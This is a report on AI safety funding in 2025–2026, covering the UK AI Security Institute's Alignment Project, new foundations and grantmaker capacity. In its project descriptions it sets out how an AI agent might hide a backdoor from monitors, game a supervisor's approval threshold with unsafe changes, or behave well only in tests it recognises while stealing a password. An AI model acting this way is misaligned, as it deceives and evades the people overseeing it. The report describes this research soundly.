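A $5 million grant would let researchers afford more of these experiments, and the preference for Tier 2 suggests that the foundation had come to see its earlier grants as too small for some of the questions it cared about. But the foundation can fund fewer people if each grant is larger. Manifund expected Schmidt Sciences to give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026, which would cover only four grants of $5 million.

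Recipients would also have less security than the headline figure implies. The foundation normally funds large multi-year projects through one-year gifts, and decides on each further year after reviewing progress. This lets it stop a failing project early, and a three-year plan may be out of date after one year in a field that changes so quickly. But a professor who hires someone for three years risks losing the funding partway through. The foundation will pay for a particular post several years in advance only if the university can show that its rules require it.

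## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, 2025–2026

Schmidt Sciences was also one of nine partners in the Alignment Project, a pooled fund that AISI launched on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The fund pays for research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. AISI runs the selection process, and other governments, companies, foundations and investors contribute money.

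The Alignment Project launched with about $20 million, twice the cost of Schmidt Sciences' first 27 projects. Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The $12 million figure is far below the $50 million that Berger reported for all technical safety research, probably because it leaves out benchmarks and other evaluations.

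### Money, computing and investment

The Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Universities and non-profits receive grants, while companies may instead receive venture capital. Venture capital investors take a share of the business and want a return, so this route suits research that could become a product, such as software that monitors AI agents, but not theoretical work such as proving theorems about misalignment.

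The computing credits matter most to academics who need to train models. They probably cost Amazon less than £5 million to provide, and recipients can spend them only with Amazon. An even split among 60 projects would give each about £83,000 in credits.

It is unclear whether the £15 million included the credits. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists them as an addition to the fund, but the British government listed them as part of what the fund would provide.

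By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, and six more partners had joined. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, almost half of the £12 million increase.

| Partner | Published contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Amazon Web Services | up to £5 million in computing credits |
| CIFAR, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | up to C$1 million (about £540,000) |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | none |
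| AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Australia's AI Safety Institute | none |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (a pooled fund) | none |
| Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures (venture investors) | none |

OpenAI's gift is about 21% of the £27 million total. The three published contributions together make up at most 41%, and that assumes the total includes Amazon's credits. The partners have not published a breakdown of the rest, so outsiders can't tell whether most of the Alignment Project's money is public or private. Some partners may have given no cash. Renaissance Philanthropy, for example, helps administer OpenAI's gift.

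### One selection process, several budgets

The partners share a selection process, but some keep their money separate. CIFAR reserved its C$1 million for Canadian research. It chose four projects and gave each C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000, leaving C$340,000, which would fund a full second year for only two of the four projects.

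Recipients sign an agreement with whichever funders pay them, and the terms can differ. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended 4 to 6 months for projects AISI funds directly and 6 to 24 months for projects in general. A university could hardly recruit a researcher in four months, let alone finish a study. AISI evidently did not insist on the shorter period, because its parent department is paying for a two-year project in Tübingen, Germany.

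Separate budgets let a partner such as CIFAR join even if it can spend money only in its own country, and applicants can still reach every partner with one proposal. But two equally good proposals may have different chances of funding because only one comes from Canada.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications by the deadline of 10 September 2025. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It therefore funded at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those it shortlisted.

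If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, or about $600,000. The AI Safety Fund's average in 2025 was $473,000. If the £27 million includes £5 million in computing credits, the average without them was about £367,000. The Canadian grants were much smaller, at about £90,000 for the first year.

About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage. Applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, 500 for what they would produce and when, and 200 for the budget. The timetable in the UK government's *The Alignment Project* gave AISI one week to choose the shortlist. Reviewers therefore had to read more than 110 applications a day, totaling close to a million words if most applicants used their full allowance. A short form saves applicants a lot of work, but hurried reviewers could easily miss an unfamiliar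 idea. AISI did not give individual feedback to applicants it rejected at this stage.

AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, one of its own specialists, who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the research plan and budget. A separate panel then judged the full proposals and gave recommendations to a selection board, which made the decisions. Sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might have argued for proposals they had helped to write.

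A proposal had to pass all five of AISI's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, the capacity of the team, and "actionability", meaning that somebody could use the results. An original proposal could therefore fail because its plan looked impractical, though the sponsors partly offset this by giving applicants a chance to fix such weaknesses before the panel saw the proposals. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, by contrast, one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a proposal funded.

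AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025, and it published the grants in February 2026. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so applicants in at least 34 of the 42 countries with applicants won nothing.

### Controlling AI systems and aligning them

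Proposals had to address at least one of two questions from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how people can stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it tries to, and how developers can build systems that do not try to.

AI control uses restrictions and monitoring to stop an AI system from causing harm, even if it tries to. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software and worries that it might hide a backdoor, a secret way for someone to get in later. To control the agent, the company could run its code in a closed environment and have a second program inspect every change. To align it, the company would have to train an agent that does not try to add a backdoor in the first place. Control does not require anyone to trust the agent, but it becomes harder as the agent gets better at hiding things. An aligned agent would be safer to use with little supervision,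 but alignment is hard to verify because a deceptive agent might pass the same tests.

AISI grouped its list of research problems by academic discipline, so that an economist, for example, could go straight to the problems that economics might help with. The list runs roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the LessWrong post that introduces the list, the institute deliberately focused on subjects that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. This was a sensible use of a new fund's money, because other funders were already paying for work on well-known problems.

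### Who received the grants

The table describes ten of the 60 projects.

| Recipient | Country | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Canada | an AI system that judges claims and has few goals of its own |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | United States | incentives and information for AI systems |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | United States | more predictable training |
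| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | United States | a mathematical model of how training produces dangerous systems |
| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | United States | data that reflect people's honest preferences |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | models that recognise tests |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Canada | guarantees from game theory for groups of agents |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Canada | simulated physics data for studying how models learn |
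| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Canada | whether corrective training can be trusted |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Canada | the statistics of very rare failures |

Five of these projects are in Canada, four in the United States and one in Germany. Eight belong to universities, one to a research institute and one to a non-profit. The ten are not representative of the 60, since CIFAR's reserved money funded four and three are at Stanford. But most use methods from economics, statistics or physics, which fits AISI's aim of bringing in people from other fields.

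The AI Safety Fund's rule on deployed models would have excluded several of these projects. Van Roy's project is purely mathematical, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Kahn wants to use data from simulated high-energy physics because, unlike with ordinary text, the researcher who generates the data knows exactly which hidden quantities produced them. The researcher can then check whether a model has learned those quantities or only a shortcut that gives the right answers.

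Kong's project concerns faults that appear once a model is in use, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. He will test whether retraining the model as it works can reliably correct such faults, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute to which he and Jiang belong. If retraining cannot do this, developers who rely on correcting a model later would need stronger safeguards before release.

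Jiang plans to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing to measure. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations, a tester who holds 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of seeing it. Statisticians who study floods or engineering failures sometimes split such an event into more common steps. Suppose the catastrophe requires a model to drift into a suspicious topic, then break a rule, then carry out a harmful action, and each step follows from the one before 1% of the time. The chance of all three is 0.01³, or one in a million, and a tester can estimate the probability of each step with a few thousand trials. The method works only if the tester has found the right steps, because the estimate would not include a catastrophe that came about in another way.

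### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Ordinary language models learn by predicting human-written text, so they can pick up errors and manipulative habits along with facts. LawZero wants its system to track where each statement in its web data came from and how far to trust the source. LawZero calls this "contextualization".

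Where a claim comes from can greatly affect how much its repetition counts as evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and five websites that are right 60% of the time all repeat it. If they reached their conclusions independently, the chance that the claim is true rises to 88%. If four of them copied the fifth, it rises to only 60%. A model that only counts how often it has read a claim would treat both cases the same.

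Scientist AI also has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system that doesn't pursue goals of its own has less reason to deceive anyone.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme divided the work in a similar way, but its checker would be a small program that verifies a formal proof. Scientist AI can handle questions that nobody knows how to express as a theorem, such as whether a new medicine is likely to damage the liver, but it offers a weaker guarantee. If LawZero rewards the proposing component whenever the checker accepts a hypothesis, the proposer may learn to be persuasive instead of correct. The written exchange may also leave out what determined the answer, as the chains of thought of reasoning models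 sometimes do.

Scientist AI also has a commercial problem, because customers want agents that carry out tasks. It might be most useful alongside such agents, estimating whether their proposed actions would cause harm.

### Incentives, information and memory

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the search for rules that produce a good outcome even when everyone acts in their own interest, and information design is the study of who should know what. Both fields could help people supervise an AI system whose goals differ from theirs.

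Suppose an AI system proposes 100 changes to a piece of software, and only 30 are safe. The supervisor can't tell which, and approves a change only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The AI's goal is to get as many approvals as possible. If it recommends all 30 safe changes and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, each recommended change is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the supervisor approves all 60. This works even if the supervisor knows how the AI chooses what to recommend.

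Now suppose the supervisor adds a test that catches half of the 70 unsafe changes. The AI recommends 30 of the remaining 35 along with the 30 safe ones. The supervisor again approves 60 changes, half of them unsafe, so the test doesn't help unless it catches more than 40 unsafe changes. A stricter standard works much better. If the supervisor requires a 90% chance of safety, the AI can get at most three unsafe changes approved along with the 30 safe ones.

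This is a standard problem in information design. Bergemann and Morris plan to extend this work by studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. An assistant that learns what its users want becomes more helpful, but it may also learn what they never check. They will also study "memory design". A company can erase an AI system's memory, unlike an employee's, which may give the company new ways to influence the system's behaviour.

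The main weakness of this approach is that economic models usually assume consistent, calculating players. In the example, the AI knows the supervisor's standard and sticks to its plan for all 100 changes. Today's AI systems are less consistent, so the results may apply better to future ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Memory is also important for testing. Suppose a developer gives an agent 99 simulated opportunities to steal a password for every real one, and erases its memory after each. The agent gains 50 points for a real theft and loses one point for each attempted theft in a test. If it can't tell the tests from the real opportunity, it would gain 50 points and lose 99 by stealing every time, so it does better by never stealing.

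An agent can defeat the scheme, however, by recognising only some of the tests. If it recognises 66 of them, it can behave well in those and steal in the other 34 cases, gaining 50 points and losing only 33. It then passes two thirds of the tests and still steals the real password.

Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping will study this ability, which they call test awareness. Schmidt Sciences and DARPA also want researchers to investigate it. The grant pays for five researchers to work on it full-time for two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). They plan to build benchmarks and look for signs of test awareness inside models. They will also train "model organisms", which are models given a deliberate fault for researchers to study.

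The team also plans to steer models by changing their internal signals. If researchers can suppress the internal signals that mark a situation as a likely test, they can see whether the model then behaves worse. This is better evidence than comparing tests with real use, which may differ in many other ways.

All the results will be open-source, so other researchers can use the tools. However, published tests may end up in the training data of later models and make those models better at recognising the tests.

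### A more predictable way to train

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. During training, an optimiser adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. This is a little like a ball rolling through hills, where height represents loss. With ordinary optimisers, the ball loses energy and settles in one of many valleys. Two valleys may be equally low, meaning that both models do equally well in training, yet one model may behave badly in new situations. Developers can't easily predict which model they will get.

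Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. It treats training as a ball that conserves its energy and keeps moving across a landscape, and the ball's behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Researchers could, in principle, use that distribution to calculate how likely training is to end in each part of the landscape.

If each training run had a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Researchers might also improve the odds by changing the loss landscape. But they would still have to recognise any aligned model among the ten, which is a large part of the original problem.

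The odds could also be much worse than 10%. If one valley is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 21,000 times as large (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), and large models have billions of weights. If a wandering ball tends to end up where there is most room, even a slight difference in shape could determine which valley it ends up in. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions instead of simple, misaligned ones, but that will be difficult if the simple ones take up most of the space.

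They plan to test the optimiser at a meaningful scale and to see whether a change to attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, speeds up training and improves the results. They will then examine whether better predictions give them any practical control. The connection between weights and behaviour is the weakest part of the plan, because a distribution over billions of weights is of little use until someone can tell which of them make a model deceptive.

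Speed matters as well. Few companies would adopt a more predictable optimiser if it made training much more expensive.

### Whether OpenAI could influence the choice

OpenAI announced its gift after most of the selection was over. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. At the average award, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects.

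The dates support most of this. AISI published its research priorities and closed applications in 2025, before OpenAI became a partner. It had planned to finish the shortlist five months before OpenAI announced the gift. OpenAI therefore had little opportunity as a donor to shape the priorities or the shortlist.

The last stage is harder to check. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each partner could score the full applications by its own criteria, and the final decisions would take account of the reviews. If OpenAI joined before the list was final, these rules would have let it help choose the extra dozen projects. OpenAI denies any influence, and no evidence contradicts the denial. But outsiders can't confirm it, because AISI's announcement of the grants did not show which partner was paying for which project.

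Anthropic and Amazon were founding partners and could score applications from the start, so the timing of their involvement doesn't help in judging their influence. A partner could also decide which applicants its contribution would support, as CIFAR did with the money it reserved. Possibly neither company scored any applications, but AISI could settle this by publishing who did.

The advisory board also had links to companies and recipients. Zico Kolter, an adviser from the launch, sat on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the time. OpenAI did not give the project any money until months later. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, worked at Google DeepMind. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and does not list choosing grants among their tasks.

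Bengio's position was more awkward, since he advised the fund and founded LawZero, which received a grant. AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but its guidance does not explain how. Few people know this subject well enough to advise on it, and many of them run groups that need money. Excluding them all would leave the fund with worse advice, so a public record of who withdrew from which decisions would be better.

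Even so, the Alignment Project is better protected from its corporate donors than the AI Safety Fund was after that fund lost its outside administrator, because a government institute wrote the agenda and ran the selection. The companies also had less reason to interfere, because a theorem about training is unlikely to embarrass them the way a harsh test result for a model they sell can. OpenAI says it wants outsiders to do this kind of conceptual work because companies have no particular advantage in it.

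The companies may also benefit regardless of which projects AISI chooses. Recipients own their discoveries but must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use them, which it can pass on to others. AISI decides case by case whether to limit recipients' publications, and projects with venture capital may have commercial secrets to protect.

AISI also depends on AI companies for access to their leading models, which it tests, and it advertises its "priority access to top models" to potential staff. It therefore has a reason to avoid offending the companies even if they give it no money.

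### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, AISI and the British government promised that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had written on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason and did not name a successor programme.

The simplest explanation is that the money had run out. AISI now says the full £27 million was awarded in the first round, so another round would have needed new contributions. AISI must have known roughly how much it had left when it promised another round, so it may have expected new partners to join or existing ones to give again.

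A shortage of staff could also have contributed. AISI's specialists had to help 101 shortlisted applicants, and AISI told recipients to expect monthly calls with their sponsors. For 60 projects, that means about 60 calls a month in addition to reviewing new applications.

The change was hardest on researchers who had planned to apply again. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for later rounds, and 41 of them had spent weeks improving theirs with a sponsor. Funding all 41 at the average award would have cost about £18 million. Another funder could use AISI's assessments to help choose the best proposals to support, if AISI and the applicants agreed to share them. AISI's Challenge Fund is at best a partial substitute, because it pays no more than £200,000 per project.

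## New foundations and pooled funds in 2026

While the Alignment Project had no money for a second round, private funders were announcing much larger sums. The table shows Manifund's 1 November estimates of how much seven of them would give to AI safety in 2026. The figures cover policy and training as well as technical research.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure | Staff on AI safety |
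|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Manifund's estimate from unpublished grants | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | a target Longview has since taken offline | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | an upper limit that includes other subjects | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million | money Astralis planned to "mobilize" | 12 |
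| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | expected total of its first round | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | private communication to Manifund | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | $10 million | one year's share of a longer commitment | 2 |

All the 2026 figures are plans or estimates, and none is a total of grants to named recipients. Manifund warns that the same money may appear in more than one row.

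### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI restructured itself as a for-profit company in October 2025 and gave a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%. At the end of that year, the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with more assets than any other American charity.

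The OpenAI Foundation gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025. It planned to spend $1 billion in 2026, about 0.6% of the value of its holdings. It is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American law that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation.

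The Foundation's AI safety work is part of a programme on "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left research to run it in March 2026, according to the newsletter Sources. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation also hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient Giving.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and building codes. He says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, which he now considers only one part of the task. His programme therefore covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as "AI model safety". Only the last is clearly technical AI safety research. The model safety work includes alignment science, independent institutions to evaluate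 models, and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely.

In June 2026, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and would publish details soon. According to Manifund, the Foundation had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. An equal split among the four subjects would give model safety about $32 million, three times the cost of Schmidt Sciences' first 27 projects. The real share could be much higher or lower.

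The Foundation has been more open about its other grants. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the projects. Two weeks later, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named all 163 non-profits that would share $50 million to explore uses of AI in their communities. Longer negotiations over safety grants, or some biosecurity recipients' reasons to avoid publicity, would not explain why the Foundation could not name any of the other recipients.

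The Foundation's $1 billion goal counts grant agreements when it approves them, and payments come later. In late September, Inside Philanthropy reported commitments of $815 million and payments of nearly $200 million, according to Manifund. By December, commitments had reached $1 billion and payments hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. TMTPost attributes these totals to the tax filing, but they must have another source because the period it covers ends in 2025.

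The Foundation may also help grantees get computing power, model access and tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models), which most charities cannot offer. A job advertisement in OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* describes a team that would obtain these resources, including one person to manage the relationship with OpenAI. Outside researchers could benefit greatly if this led to deeper access than paying customers get, but they would also depend on OpenAI for both money and research material.

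Researchers cannot apply for the OpenAI Foundation's safety grants, and in August the Foundation described its resilience team as "still small". The Foundation says Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined its board in September.

### Five funders and their donors

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, mainly advises donors who give at least $1 million a year. It recommends grants, and the donors make the final decisions. It also runs its own funds, including the Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview finds most grant opportunities through its own research and occasionally publishes a request for proposals.

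Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. In recruitment material, it said it aimed to move $200 million in 2026 and become the field's second-largest funder, but it later removed that page and now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger". The total on its website for money directed to reducing AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, though the increase may include multi-year grants or reflect a change in how Longview counts.

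Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit formerly called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and then Polaris Ventures. It makes grants as well as for-profit investments in its areas of interest, and it does not seek donations. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, and seven of the largest would use up its 2026 budget. Its staff find most recipients themselves. Macroscopic also accepts proposals by email but does not reply to most.

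The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a sister foundation in Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and says that none of them dominates. It has the strictest donor rules in this group, accepting no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. In its first 18 months it gave more than $30 million to more than 15 recipients, or about $2 million each. In August 2026 it said it had mobilised over $60 million that year and hoped to reach $100 million. It aims to grant $100 million in 2027, which suggests that it will hold some of the 2026 money for later grants.

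JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fund urgent work quickly. He raises money from several donors and has no open application process. The fund reports making more than 150 grants, but outsiders know little about most of them. In the first ten months of 2026, it made 28 grants through the Manifund platform, one of several channels it uses. These grants totaled $2.77 million, an average of about $99,000 each.

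Estimates of the fund's total giving in 2026 range from $25 million in Manifund's database of grants to $40 million in the table. The fund's giving since 2023 totals $47 million in the database, but identified grants make up only 9% of that. The fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million. The $40 million figure should therefore carry less weight than the others in the table.

Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, promised €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund on 14 September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. That is between about €7 million and €17 million a year, depending on how quickly Beckers chooses to spend it. Anyone can apply with a curriculum vitae and a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to decide or arrange a call within 21 days. It prefers to choose people and then support what they want to do, whether that is a few months of research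 or building an organisation.

### How much reaches technical research

None of these five funders publishes a figure for technical research, but their programmes and known recipients give some idea.

Macroscopic's only named AI programme is on governance. Its other AI interests include misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and work on reason and democracy, so technical research probably gets a small part of it.

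Astralis concentrates on safety expertise and international cooperation in Asia and on AI governance in Europe. Its named recipients include the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a safety centre in Singapore and a legal team that works on EU law. Some of the Singapore centre's work may be technical, but most of the money appears to go to policy.

Technical researchers have a better chance with the GTR fund, whose subjects include cybersecurity and loss of control over AI systems. Its parent foundation has supported Apollo Research, which tests AI agents for deception and also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The other three grantees Manifund names are a policy centre, an organisation for whistleblowers and a German AI safety group.

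Zhang's fund contributed to the Alignment Project, so at least some of its money went to technical research. Longview's technical funding is the hardest to judge, because it works on AI risk as a whole and its published totals do not separate funding for laboratories from funding for lobbying groups. Even a quarter of its $200 million target would equal everything Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety in 2024.

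### Lightcone Commons and faster rounds

Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It adapts the S-process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for dividing a budget among applicants. Habryka redesigned parts of the process to save applicants and evaluators time, and opened it to more donors. Donors can join if they are seriously considering giving at least $50,000 through the round.

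The most important change is speed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a round, while Lightcone Commons aims to run one every month. Habryka hopes to reach that pace in early 2027 and to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

For even faster decisions, invited "direct grantors" can make grants on their own. If one of them gives a researcher $50,000 and the next round allocates $120,000 to the same project, $50,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget and the researcher receives the other $70,000. This resembles a speculation grant, though with monthly rounds the grantor would get the money back much sooner.

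Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to Lightcone Commons and 2% to the evaluators. Large donors pay less, so on a $45 million round the evaluators would receive at most $900,000, or $60,000 each if all 15 shared it equally. Several of them, including Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander, had also evaluated applicants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the new process adds less new judgement than 15 first-time evaluators would.

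Lightcone Commons now expects the first round to total $45 million, far more than the $15 million to $25 million Habryka originally expected. His tentative list of donors in July totaled about $24 million, including $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons has not said who is providing the rest.

Recommendations were due around 23 October. Lightcone Commons had published no results by 1 November, but it had evidently told some applicants the outcome, because the prediction-market company Manifold Markets said the donors had decided to give it $275,000. Most definitions of technical safety research would not include that grant.

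The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small programme that is moving to the platform, has a clearer technical purpose. It funds research on making AI systems accept correction or shutdown by people. In its first round, run by email, it divided $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants. The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

About $2 million of the first Lightcone Commons round came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds closed in August 2026. The fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, and had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. Most of the decline in its giving came before the closure, with the annual total falling from $5–6 million through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025.

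The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. They had about $3.7 million left. Roughly $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the other $0.9 million was for starting a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund.

The new fund normally makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and supports technical safety and governance. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, whereas its predecessor relied on part-time managers. It still has to raise most of its money, and none of its grants were public by 1 November.

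BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now meets some of the demand for small grants. It had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by the same date, almost all in 2026. But about $5.7 million of that was for helping people change careers, and BlueDot itself has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A researcher who would once have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund can now apply to more funders, though few are likely to pay for a year of independent technical work.

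### Offers from Nvidia and Mercor

The largest corporate offer of 2026 came in October, when the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, compared with up to £5 million in Amazon credits for the whole Alignment Project.

Researchers who train or run large models could use this much computing, but it will not pay their salaries. Like Amazon's credits, it probably costs the company less than its stated value.

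Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, promised $5 million for safety research in September. Topics include interpretability, oversight and models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. Awards can cover researchers' time, the cost of using AI models and the time of experts on Mercor's platform, so the company may get some of the money back as revenue. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain. Start-ups may apply only if they do not sell AI training data, which rules out Mercor's competitors.

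### What Anthropic's founders and employees might give

All these sums are small beside what Anthropic's shareholders could give. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Forbes estimated that each owned just over 1.8% of the company. At the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, each pledge was worth roughly $5.4 billion, or $37.8 billion in total. Transformer noted that the total was almost ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

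The same pledges would be worth about $85 billion at the $850 billion valuation implied by speculative trading in the spring. Employees have also promised shares that could be worth billions, and Anthropic has said it will match their contributions.

Most of this wealth consists of shares in a private company, which are hard to sell. An initial public offering would let the public buy the shares on a stock exchange, though founders and employees usually have to wait some months after an offering before selling theirs. Some people expected Anthropic's offering as early as October 2026, but it had not happened by mid-November.

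Even after an offering, there are several steps between a pledge and a grant. The founders' pledges are not legally binding and do not reserve the money for AI safety. A founder can fulfil a pledge by putting shares in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. American donors get their tax deduction immediately but face no legal deadline for passing the money on. These accounts held more than $326 billion in the 2024 financial year, and over a third of them make no grants in a typical year.

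A small part of the $37.8 billion could still change the field. If the founders gave away 5% of it each year and a tenth of that went to technical safety research, researchers would receive $189 million a year. That is more than the roughly $140 million in grants that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made in 2025. A fall in Anthropic's share price or a founder's change of mind could reduce the founders' giving.

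Some people in the field have urged others not to make career decisions that depend on this money. They remember people who left jobs to start safety projects, counting on the FTX Future Fund. Anthropic's large business makes its position different from FTX's, but a new organisation that hires staff before the gifts arrive takes a similar risk.

Others worry that donors who became rich through Anthropic may prefer to fund research that helps companies build AI safely rather than campaigns to stop them from building it. That preference would probably be good for technical researchers' budgets, but less good for research whose results might embarrass Anthropic. Astralis could otherwise offer these donors some distance from the company, but it would not accept money from Anthropic employees.

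### Whether there are enough grantmakers

A donor who wants to give away $100 million well needs people who can find projects, judge them and negotiate with recipients. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

The best evidence that this shortage matters comes from his own organisation. Its technical safety team tripled in size in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 (Berger's figure was roughly $50 million) to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that the average dollar did about as much good as before. If it had already been funding all the good projects in 2024, the extra grants should have been noticeably worse. Tyler John, a former grantmaker there, said good proposals had been rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

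This evidence is useful but limited, because the team was assessing its own grants, many of them too recent to have produced results. There may also have been more good projects in 2025, since more researchers were looking for work in AI safety and AI agents had given them more to study.

The new funders also have few staff relative to their funding. Dividing the 2026 figures in the table by the number of staff gives rough estimates of $9 million per person at Macroscopic, $11 million at Longview, $40 million at Zhang's fund and $83 million at the OpenAI Foundation. Someone responsible for $83 million has little time for a $50,000 application, so such a funder will tend to make large grants to organisations it already knows, or pay another grantmaker to handle the small ones.

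Funders could hire more full-time grantmakers. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving, has said that its strategy is underdeveloped and that even junior staff can help develop it. But people who are good at evaluating technical proposals could often be good researchers too, so each hire may mean less research gets done. Part-time evaluators, such as those at Lightcone Commons, can keep their other jobs, but they are more likely to know or compete with the applicants.

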